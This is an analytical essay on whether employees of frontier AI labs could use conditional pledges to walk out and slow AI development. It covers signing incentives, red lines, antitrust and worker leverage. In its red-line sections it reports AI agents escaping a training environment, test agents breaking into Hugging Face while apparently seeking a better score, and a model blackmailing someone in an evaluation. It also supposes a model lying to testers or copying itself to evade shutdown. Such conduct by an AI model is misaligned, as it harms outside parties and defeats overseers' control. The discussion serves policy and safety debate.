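An employee may also be tempted to let others make the sacrifice. In Cashman's game she benefits only if she signs, because the benefit comes from speaking under her own name. But if all she wants is slower AI development, she benefits from a successful walkout even if she stays at her desk. Her signature then matters only if exactly 199 others sign. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, and a slowdown is worth $550,000 to her, signing has an expected value of $550, much less than it costs her. A pledge therefore probably depends on people who feel some duty to take part.

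### Will the others keep their promise?

Reaching 200 signatures doesn't guarantee that 200 people will stop work. Suppose the employee thinks that, once the pledge takes effect, enough signers will follow through with probability *f*. If they don't, she will have stopped work with too few others, at a loss of *L*. Her expected gain from signing becomes

*p[fv − (1 − f)L] − c*

If *L* is $200,000 and *f* is 90%, a pledge that reaches its threshold is worth only $25,000 to her instead of $50,000.

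| Her estimate of the chance that 199 others sign | Expected gain if follow-through is certain | Expected gain if follow-through is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$2,500 | −$2,750 |
| 5% | −$500 | −$1,750 |
| 10% | $2,000 | −$500 |
| 50% | $22,000 | $9,500 |

She now needs a 12% chance of success before she signs. If she thinks follow-through is only 80% likely, signing is never worth it, even if she is certain that the pledge will reach 200 names.

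An organizer can reduce doubt about whether enough signers will stop work by collecting more names than the walkout needs. Cashman derives an upper limit on the risk that too few people respond to a public call to action, and the same formula can apply to a pledge. If a walkout needs 200 people, 250 sign, and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping work, the chance that too few stop is below 1%.

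But the signers' decisions probably would not be independent. On the evening before the walkout, the company could email all its staff, offering a bonus to anyone who came in and reminding visa holders what dismissal would mean. Many signers might then change their minds for the same reason, so the extra 50 names would offer much less protection. Signers might also wait to see who else had stopped work, and if they all waited, the walkout would not begin.

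### Would a bonus for signing help?

A dominance assurance contract addresses the fear of wasted effort by paying people who sign if the contract fails. In one of Tabarrok's examples, ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800, so each has to contribute $80. If fewer than ten contribute, the organizer returns their money and pays each contributor $5. Each person therefore does better by contributing, whatever the others do, because they gain $5 if the project fails and $20 if it goes ahead.

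The commenter who suggested such a contract for AI labs gave some possible terms. If at least 90% of the engineers at each of several named labs signed by the end of 2024, they would all quit. Otherwise everyone who had signed would get $500.

A $500 bonus, paid if the pledge fails, might be nearly enough to persuade someone who wants the pledge to succeed and is put off only by the small expected loss from signing. With a 5% chance of success and no doubt about follow-through, the employee in the example expected to lose $500 by signing. She would have a 95% chance of receiving the bonus, so it would add $475 to her expected outcome and leave her $25 short.

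Paying signers a $500 bonus if the pledge fails would do almost nothing to persuade an engineer who does not think a successful walkout is worth her shares. If quitting would cost her $3 million and she puts no value on the result, the bonus makes signing worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of success is below about 1 in 6,000. At a 5% chance, the bonus would have to be about $158,000. If a pledge at a lab with 1,000 engineers needed 900 signatures and got 899, a sponsor might then owe $142 million. Some engineers might refuse to sign in exchange for a share of that money.

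The bonus also rewards people who sign without intending to stop work. They can collect $500 if the pledge fails and back out if it succeeds. Their signatures would make the pledge look stronger than it is, and colleagues who suspected this would trust the count less.

Paying signers a refund bonus when a pledge fails is also hard to combine with secrecy. A custodian can destroy the list of signers when an ordinary pledge fails, but a sponsor who promised bonuses has to pay each signer, and the bank transfers could identify them. Laboratory experiments with refund bonuses don't involve that risk.

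### Why won't one company stop alone?

Many lab employees think stopping work at one company would mainly help its rivals. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said in a comment that akrolsmir preserved, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

Anthropic has made a promise that resembles a conditional pledge. In June 2026, four months after dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, the company published an essay on self-improving AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic warned that pausing alone would only change which company was in front, and that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

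Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The comparison may be too pessimistic. Suppose each of two labs values a joint pause at 3, a continued race at 1 and pausing alone at 0. If racing ahead while the other pauses is worth 2, each lab prefers to pause once it is sure the other has, much like the employees in Cashman's game. If racing ahead is worth 4, each prefers to cheat, and the labs need someone to punish cheating. Anthropic's essay fits the first case, but Felstead thinks labs would have huge incentives to defect, as in the second.

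A lab can at least stop briefly on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September, after an AI agent broke out of its training environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". A pause to deal with a problem in a lab's own systems is easier to justify to investors than a pause until the whole industry becomes safer.

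The belief that rivals are more reckless can discourage employees at every lab from signing. An Anthropic researcher may think OpenAI is less careful, while an OpenAI researcher thinks the same of Meta, so both feel a responsibility to keep working. In the signing game, their doubt is about *v* rather than *p*. A researcher should refuse to sign if a successful stoppage at her lab would make the world more dangerous, even if she is certain that 199 colleagues will sign.

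### What limits have the companies proposed?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed limits that several labs could adopt. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, and admitted that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

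Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wanted limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. They argued that the rules should be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The companies' plan was therefore about as unfinished as the employees' pledges.

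Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to using perplexity alone because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

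Some evidence supports this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading labs' unreleased models behave similarly, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

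Labs would also need to know that their rivals were keeping to the limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as the company's internal risk teams have. If other labs did the same, each would have less reason to suspect the others of cheating.

A firm agreement might be illegal. Under US antitrust law, courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause this way. Firm commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also be evidence of an agreement. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case could deter labs from cooperating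 even when cooperation would clearly be beneficial.

If the executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also signed a cross-lab pledge to stop work, their companies' lawyers would probably worry that it looked like an agreement between the companies, even though a pledge by employees is not one.

### Can one country slow down alone?

An agreement among US companies would still leave out China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and was more afraid of an arms race between the US and China, according to his comment in the list akrolsmir saved. The Trump administration has used the same rivalry as a reason not to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

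*America First*, a Substack post, questions this reasoning. People who fear that China would overtake the US sometimes also argue that Chinese labs have advanced by copying public American models. If Chinese labs depend on American progress, slowing American models should slow Chinese ones too, and the US might be able to act alone. This is plausible for a short slowdown. In a longer one, Chinese developers could catch up with the best American models, and they may then be able to make progress on their own.

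### Which labs should a pledge cover?

If a pledge covers only one lab, colleagues can object that it would help that lab's rivals. A pledge that covers every lab avoids this objection, but it may never take effect. The May 2026 proposal required enough signatures at each of seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each lab had an independent 50% chance of reaching its threshold, the chance of all seven doing so would be less than 1%. Success at one lab would probably encourage employees at the others, so the true odds might be better, but reaching seven thresholds would still be much harder than reaching one.

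The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest how uneven support might be. Of the 1,134 signers on the list that akrolsmir saved, all but 18 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called xAI the only lab conspicuously missing. If the same people had signed a pledge that needed just 20 signatures per lab, it would have failed. Researchers in China had little reason to sign a request to the US government, so their absence is weaker evidence of their views.

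An organizer could compromise with a pledge that covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three thresholds are easier to reach than seven, and staff at each lab would know that their two closest American rivals had stopped too. Someone whose main fear is China would still refuse to sign, and although she could sign a seven-lab pledge, she would probably expect it to fail.

### Why ask a government instead?

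A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, and it doesn't need a participation threshold. Felstead argues that it would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. An employee who thinks that only governments can stop the race can sign *Pacing the Frontier* and refuse a pledge without being inconsistent.

Some signers apparently preferred government action. Mowshowitz records that Vie McCoy of OpenAI liked the statement because it asked the government to do something labs could not do on their own. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation in a comment on akrolsmir's list. But Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Only 70 signers left comments, all on a request to the government, so people who preferred government action were probably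 overrepresented.

Governments and labs have each asked the other to go first. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs themselves to agree immediately on a way to pace development. The same month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for international standards with the United States in the lead.

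Employees could combine a pledge with their request to the US government by promising to stop work if, by a certain date, it has not begun building the tools they asked for. This would put pressure on the government as well as their employers, but critics could still object that a pledge made only at American labs helps China.

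## Do employees agree on what should make them act?

Lab employees who have spoken publicly about AI worry about different harms, and those who fear the same harm disagree about how likely it is. People can sign an open letter without settling these differences, but agreeing on a red line is harder because everyone who signs the pledge has to accept the same event as a reason to stop work.

### Which harm, and how likely is it?

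Alex Turner began his campaign at Google after federal officers killed at least two people in January 2026. He had learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, as he explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over self-improving AI, and Mills reports that his breaking point was models becoming harder to monitor, combined with the pressure to win. Each man might have sympathized with the other's cause without being willing to resign over it.

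The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir saved show a wider range of worries. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment as well as to safety. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many plans for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

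Signers also disagreed about how dangerous AI development is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so within a couple of years. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, while David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon.

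Employees meant different things by "slowing down." Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move more of their effort into safety research rather than do less research overall. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

Surveys of machine learning researchers suggest that worry is common, although most of the people surveyed do not work at frontier labs. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced AI. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade at more than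 10% but considers the risk from current models low. An employee could therefore share his estimates and still see no reason to stop work today.

The 2023 edition of the survey asked about other harms. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* gives these shares of respondents who were substantially or extremely concerned:

- 86% about disinformation, such as deepfakes
- 79% about the manipulation of public opinion
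- 73% about AI-enabled bioweapons
- 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations

Since 73% had this level of concern about bioweapons and 73% about authoritarian control, at least 46% must have had it about both. Many researchers therefore share several worries, but the survey didn't measure whether they would give up a job over them. Disinformation worried the most people, yet few lab employees would probably resign because someone used their company's model to make a deepfake.

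### Four red lines at one lab

Suppose 240 of the 1,000 employees at the hypothetical lab are willing to stop work over something, and a pledge needs 200 signatures. The 240 fall into three groups. Ninety care most about what governments do with AI, 80 want to act on harm that is already happening, and 70 fear losing control of more advanced systems. An organizer proposes four red lines, and each group accepts two of them.

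| Red line | First group (90) | Second group (80) | Third group (70) | Total willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab sells AI that picks targets without human control | Yes | No | No | 90 |
| The lab sells AI for mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | No | 170 |
| One of the lab's models breaks into another company's computers | No | Yes | Yes | 150 |
| The lab lets AI run most of its AI research | No | No | Yes | 70 |

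None of the red lines gets 200 signatures, even though 240 people are willing to stop work. A pledge that took effect when the lab crossed any of the four would not solve the problem, because every signer would have to promise to stop work over two events that she does not think justify it.

The first group could accept the line about break-ins in exchange for the third group accepting the line about surveillance, which would give both lines 240 supporters. But someone in the first group might then have to risk her job over a break-in that she considers a botched test. The organizer could instead lower the threshold to 150, which both lines would meet, but 150 people might be too few to stop work safely.

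*We Will Not Be Divided* was much easier to draft because it asked Google and OpenAI to refuse only two military uses of AI, both of which Anthropic had already refused. Employees could sign it whether they opposed all military work or supported most of it. The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios.

OpenAI's staff needed to agree on even less in November 2023. They could want Sam Altman back without sharing a view of AI risk. The board had already fired him, so nobody had to predict or specify in advance what it might do.

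### When does a red line come too late?

The more serious an event is, the more employees will accept it as a reason to leave, but the less they may be able to achieve by leaving. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, the LessWrong post that proposed the resignation contract, gives an example of a less serious event, expressing doubt that anyone would give up millions of dollars because Anthropic's model Claude "kinda blackmailed someone in an evaluation".

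At the hypothetical lab, perhaps 30 of the 240 willing employees would stop work if a model lied to its testers, 150 if it broke into another company, and 220 if it copied itself onto outside computers and evaded shutdown for a week. Only the last event would lead more than 200 people to stop work, and by then stopping would not recover the escaped copy.

A red line about self-improving AI has a similar problem. Once AI does most of the research, the lab may need its human researchers much less, so threatening to stop work would give them less leverage. An earlier line, such as AI doing a quarter of the research, would leave them with more leverage, but fewer employees would probably sign.

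Even people who agree on what is unacceptable may disagree about whether it has happened. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In May 2025 the company turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of the risks it tracked was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

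If one Anthropic employee had promised to leave when the company could no longer show that the risk was low, and another had promised to leave when the evidence showed that it was high, the first would have left in May 2025 and the second would still have been working there in February 2026. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act.

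### How could a company stay inside the wording?

A red line can take a lot of drafting, as Turner's proposal to Google shows. He later published a version of it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The framework sets limits for a company rather than conditions for resigning, but a pledge about military AI would need similar definitions.

Turner expected Google's cloud division to push contracts through any loophole, and spent dozens of hours testing the wording of his two rules. One forbids using the company's AI to select and attack targets without "appropriate human control". A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to assess each one breaks this rule, even if a person nominally approves every strike. The other rule restricts using bulk data to profile people who are not already under investigation. It covers data that an agency buys as well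 as data it gathers itself, however the agency defines "collection".

The rule on targeting still requires someone to judge each case separately. Turner proposed a review body of seven senior staff who would see the government's legal analysis. Other employees would normally learn from a yearly report how many times management had overruled the body. Those who had pledged to resign over such a contract might not find out about it until months after the company signed it.

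A pledge could avoid some of these problems by using a threshold from the company's own safety policy, since the company would then decide when the threshold had been reached. But the pledge would also give the company a reason to decide that it had not been. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause even if its competitors did not. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, lists this incentive among the reasons Anthropic changed its policy.

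In August, OpenAI did declare that it had reached a threshold at which its own policy required it to pause development. It judged that Astra, then an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused for two weeks. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's higher security standards might have required a pause of years. Even if companies are fairly honest about thresholds that require a two-week pause, they may be much less honest about ones that require a pause of years.

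A pledge tied to a company's threshold would give the company another reason not to announce that a model had crossed it, because the announcement would also start a walkout. Management and the signers would both have a reason to pressure the employees who test the models, since the test results could decide whether 200 colleagues had to stop work.

### Would February's policy change have counted?

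The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, omits the company's earlier commitment to pause on its own if it could not control its models' risks. In some ways this change would have been an ideal red line, because the company announced it itself, on a definite date, and staff could still have objected before anyone came to harm.

But some of the staff most concerned about safety supported the change. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year. He thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good, and that the new policy would do more to reduce risk. According to GovAI, the company's main argument was that pausing alone would let less responsible rivals take the lead.

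Another Anthropic employee had written down some events that would make him quit, including a severe or willful violation of the safety policy. In a public discussion after the February change, he said the change did not count, because updating a policy is not the same as violating it. He also thought the new version was a better response to the situation. A critic replied that most people had understood the original commitment as "we won't do this", not as a promise to change the policy before doing it.

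The same disagreement appears in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One commenter, who had talked to many Anthropic employees, wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing jobs. A reply, apparently from Karnofsky, said that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

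These comments show that a red line against "violating" the policy would have been useless in February. A red line against removing the commitment to pause would have been much clearer, but people who considered the commitment a mistake would not have signed such a pledge. The comments don't show how Anthropic's staff as a whole felt, because many came from outsiders and employees who objected had reasons to keep quiet.

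### What about the break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability actually broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir saved. Fortune reports that this and other incidents spooked many researchers inside the labs. According to Mills, Coxon also cited the summer's hacking incidents as evidence of danger when he resigned in September. But Smith responded by signing a request to the government, and Hadfield, who said the pace of progress was not yet dangerous, signed the same request.

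A pledge to stop work if a model attacked another company would have taken effect in July, unless it made an exception for tests, which some signers might have wanted. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so one employee could blame the test's poor isolation and expect better security to fix the problem. A colleague could answer that she had feared agents that would attack a real company to get a better score.

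OpenAI tightened its security in August but said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reports. If a pledge had allowed the company time to fix the problem, signers would have had to decide whether these measures were enough.

One advantage of this kind of red line over February's would have been that the same wording could have applied at several companies within weeks, because models from other labs also broke into outside systems during tests that summer. Someone worried about giving rivals an advantage would have had less reason to refuse.

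### What did Anthropic say in November?

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis, so the company can meet the threshold before the full speed-up appears.

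A pledge that used Anthropic's own threshold would have taken effect that day. One that required an observed speed-up might not have, although METR had estimated five days earlier that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. So of two pledges that looked almost identical when employees signed them, one could have required them to act and the other not.

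It is hard to judge how many employees would have accepted either version, partly because the change was gradual. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, had already written in his July comment that models did more of the work every month and had significantly sped up the company's progress. An employee who kept working through those months might not see why a sentence in a securities filing should make her stop.

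The date would also have been very hard for signers. Anthropic went public nine days after the statement, so signers would have had to stop work just before they could sell any shares on the market.

### Can a pledge do without a red line?

The May 2026 pledge avoids these disputes because it takes effect as soon as enough people sign. All 240 willing employees at the hypothetical lab could sign it for their own reasons, and it would pass its threshold of 200. Nobody would have to define mass surveillance or decide whether a test had gone badly enough.

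Employees signing a pledge without a red line would still have to agree that things are already bad enough to stop work. Edwards-Appell might think so, but Hadfield apparently did not in July. He wanted the option to slow down later, which is what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for. The pledge would not let him commit to stopping later but not now, so he would have to refuse, or sign and hope that the 200th signature took a long time to arrive.

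Signers would also disagree about what should bring them back to work. The May pledge sets a fixed period, after which they could return whatever the company had done. If they wanted to win something by stopping, they would need a demand, and their earlier disagreements would come up again. Suppose the hypothetical lab offered to refuse all work on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The first group might go back, leaving 150 people on strike, fewer than the 200 they had thought they needed.

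An organizer could instead ask people to sign a general promise and then hold a vote after each serious event. If 200 signers agreed that the event was bad enough, they would all stop work. They could judge what had happened rather than try to describe it years ahead. But the company would not know beforehand what to avoid, and the signers would be deciding while managers were pressing them to stay at work.

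## Would a walkout change anything?

Suppose a pledge reached its threshold and all 200 signers, out of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 employees, stopped work for three months. The lab would lose their labor, management might offer something to get them back, and the public might pay more attention to the risks of AI. An employee who doubts that any of this would matter has little reason to sign, even if the organizer protects her well.

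### How long would the delay be?

If every employee contributed equally, losing a fifth of them would slow the lab's research by 20%, a delay of about 18 days over three months. If the 200 who left included enough key people to halve the pace, the delay would be about six weeks.

The field as a whole would lose less time than the lab if a rival took the lead. Suppose the walkout cuts the lab's pace by a fraction *s* for *K* months, and the closest rival still at full strength is *G* months behind. The best models then arrive later by roughly

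*min(sK, G)*

Halving the lab's pace for three months delays it by a month and a half (*sK*). If the closest rival is one month behind, it overtakes the lab, and the field is delayed by only one month. If the two labs are level, the field is barely delayed. A walkout across several labs would delay the field more, because the closest rival still at full strength would probably be further behind.

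Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks that letting rivals catch up is dangerous in itself. A company with a lead can afford precautions, such as delaying a model when something looks wrong, and without that lead it would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

The delay also depends on who walks out. Alex Turner thought ten hard-to-replace people at Google DeepMind might matter more than 100 engineers. Lovely notes that researchers at the leading companies can command billion-dollar pay packages, which gives Turner's view some support, since employers wouldn't offer that much to people they could replace in a month.

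Ordinary software engineers are in a weaker position. JS Tan, who co-wrote a book on tech workers, says in an interview with Blanc (*How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, 2026) that employers became less willing to spend on salaries and perks when interest rates rose in 2022. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) also cites AI as a major reason tech workers have lost power. A lab could probably hire replacements for many of its engineers, and US law would let it keep the replacements permanently after most strikes.

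### How much of the work still needs people?

AI agents can do the work of some employees who walk out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's researchers rely on agents. The estimates below, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are for work the agents finished without human help.

| Work given to agents | Estimated success | Period |
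|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing the code that runs trained models | 25% | August 1 to October 18 |

Even among the shorter tasks, more than half still needed a person. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the rise since March could reflect a better choice of tasks. The company also said that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

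If the people who monitor training runs walked out, AI agents could take over much of their work. Agents would be much less able to replace the engineers who write the code that runs trained models, but a walkout by those engineers might hurt the company's customers before it slowed the research.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that losing 40% of a team's people would do no more damage than switching off its agents, and a walkout by a fifth of the staff would do less.

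Answers to hypothetical questions like this deserve some suspicion. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought the company's survey of how staff used its models was weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

People who direct many agents could become harder to replace, at least for a while. EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that this use has been rising very fast. If one of the heaviest users left, her projects might stall until a colleague worked out what the agents were doing. Outsiders can't tell whether that would take a day or a month.

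### What happens to a pledge that waits?

Lovely argues that AI workers' leverage is near its peak. Researchers are hard to replace for now, but many of them are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, their employers will be able to buy computer chips instead of hiring people. In May 2026, he expected this to happen after the end of that year.

Employees could lose much of their leverage before AI automates all research. METR criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before that point.

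Suppose 200 people can slow the hypothetical lab by 20% today, and the share of research that needs people halves every year. The same 200 could slow it by only 10% after one year and 5% after two. By then the organizer would need 800 signatures, four-fifths of the staff, to have the effect that 200 have now. The yearly halving is invented, but OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

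An employee who believes a walkout will matter less over time has a reason to act soon. She can sign a letter or resign today, whereas a pledge might take a year to get enough signatures, and another year could pass before the lab crosses the pledge's red line. The events most likely to persuade her colleagues to sign, such as AI taking over more of the research, would also make their signatures less valuable.

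### What would management give up to get them back?

A company may make a concession that costs less than the walkout. If a walkout would cost the hypothetical lab $100 million, the lab should be willing to drop a $50 million contract, but it would not delay its next model by six months if that cost $5 billion. The May 2026 pledge contains no demands, so management couldn't end the stoppage by agreeing to one.

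Google employees have won a smaller concession without a pledge. After widespread staff opposition, the company chose not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, in 2019. Palantir took over the work. Lovely adds that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven, so Google's withdrawal did not keep advanced AI out of the program for long.

By 2026 the Pentagon had more companies to choose from. Google's agreement on classified work came alongside similar ones with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A walkout that stopped Google alone would have left the Pentagon with six other suppliers. Lovely answers that employees at those companies have leverage too, and that one refusal can set an example for others.

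A company can also pay people to stay. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. According to a New York Times report that Lovely cites, Google raised pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their employers sign military contracts, but doesn't expect them to stop the companies from automating AI research, which the companies want most. If he is right, an employee who objects to a surveillance contract has more to gain from bargaining than one who fears self-improving AI.

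In May, some Google DeepMind staff discussed abstaining from work on core products while still making minor updates to avoid detection. This would make it hard for management to identify the strikers, but also hard for the strikers to prove that there were enough of them to bargain with.

### One resignation that reached 100 million people

Jacob Coxon showed in September that one person can attract a lot of attention. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the early stage of training a model. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

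Some of the attention to Coxon's resignation depended on colleagues who stayed. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

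Coxon's resignation also prompted Joe Benton to explain why he had recently left Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he was about to join METR because he thinks governments won't restrain AI development unless people outside the companies can see how fast it is moving. A resignation like his moves a researcher to a job where he may have more influence.

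If 200 people left together, they would probably get more attention than Coxon did, but not 200 times more. They would also be repeating a warning that the public has already heard from the companies' own leaders. Yoshua Bengio says when he briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his.

Giving up their jobs could still make the signers more believable. Huamani notes that skeptics have seen the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon said that his own warning was not a "marketing stunt". That accusation would be harder to make against 200 people who had just quit. But attention does not guarantee a change in policy. In the same week as Coxon's posts, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

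### Should worried employees leave or stay?

In October Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In the newsletter Transformer, he granted that they had real reasons to stay, because insiders have far more information and resources than the public (Bengio, 2026). But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

He could also offer some of them jobs. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. If it spent $200 million entirely on salaries, it could pay 200 people $400,000 a year for two and a half years, but it could not match their equity at the labs.

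The blogger Scott Alexander soon argued against this kind of advice in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and that worried employees should quit regardless of their role.

Scott Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, according to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without a pause, he thinks humanity's best chance is for the companies that care most about safety to stay ahead, and that they would be weaker if their worried employees quit. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point but still expects reasonable versions of SURA to help. He also thinks someone building a technology that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

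In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also disagrees with Alexander. As he describes the plan, careful companies would race ahead, pause together when their AI was about to become dangerous, make it as safe as they could, and release it just before competitors caught up. He objects that this amounts to accelerating because "we are the good guys", and that people on the other side of a conflict usually feel just as sure that they are right.

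Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

Signers of a conditional pledge stop work only if enough others do, which is not quite what either side was arguing about. A pledge covering the leading labs would be closer to Alexander's second choice than to SURA. If it covered only Anthropic, it would weaken that company but not its rivals, so Alexander's objection would apply.

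Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited step. One company would stop training more capable models, move the researchers to safety or product work, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. Irving doubts that a promise to pause only if others do would be easier for a company to make, since it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether the others had paused. Employees have a slight advantage because a custodian can count signatures, but they would find it just as hard to tell whether another lab had really slowed down.

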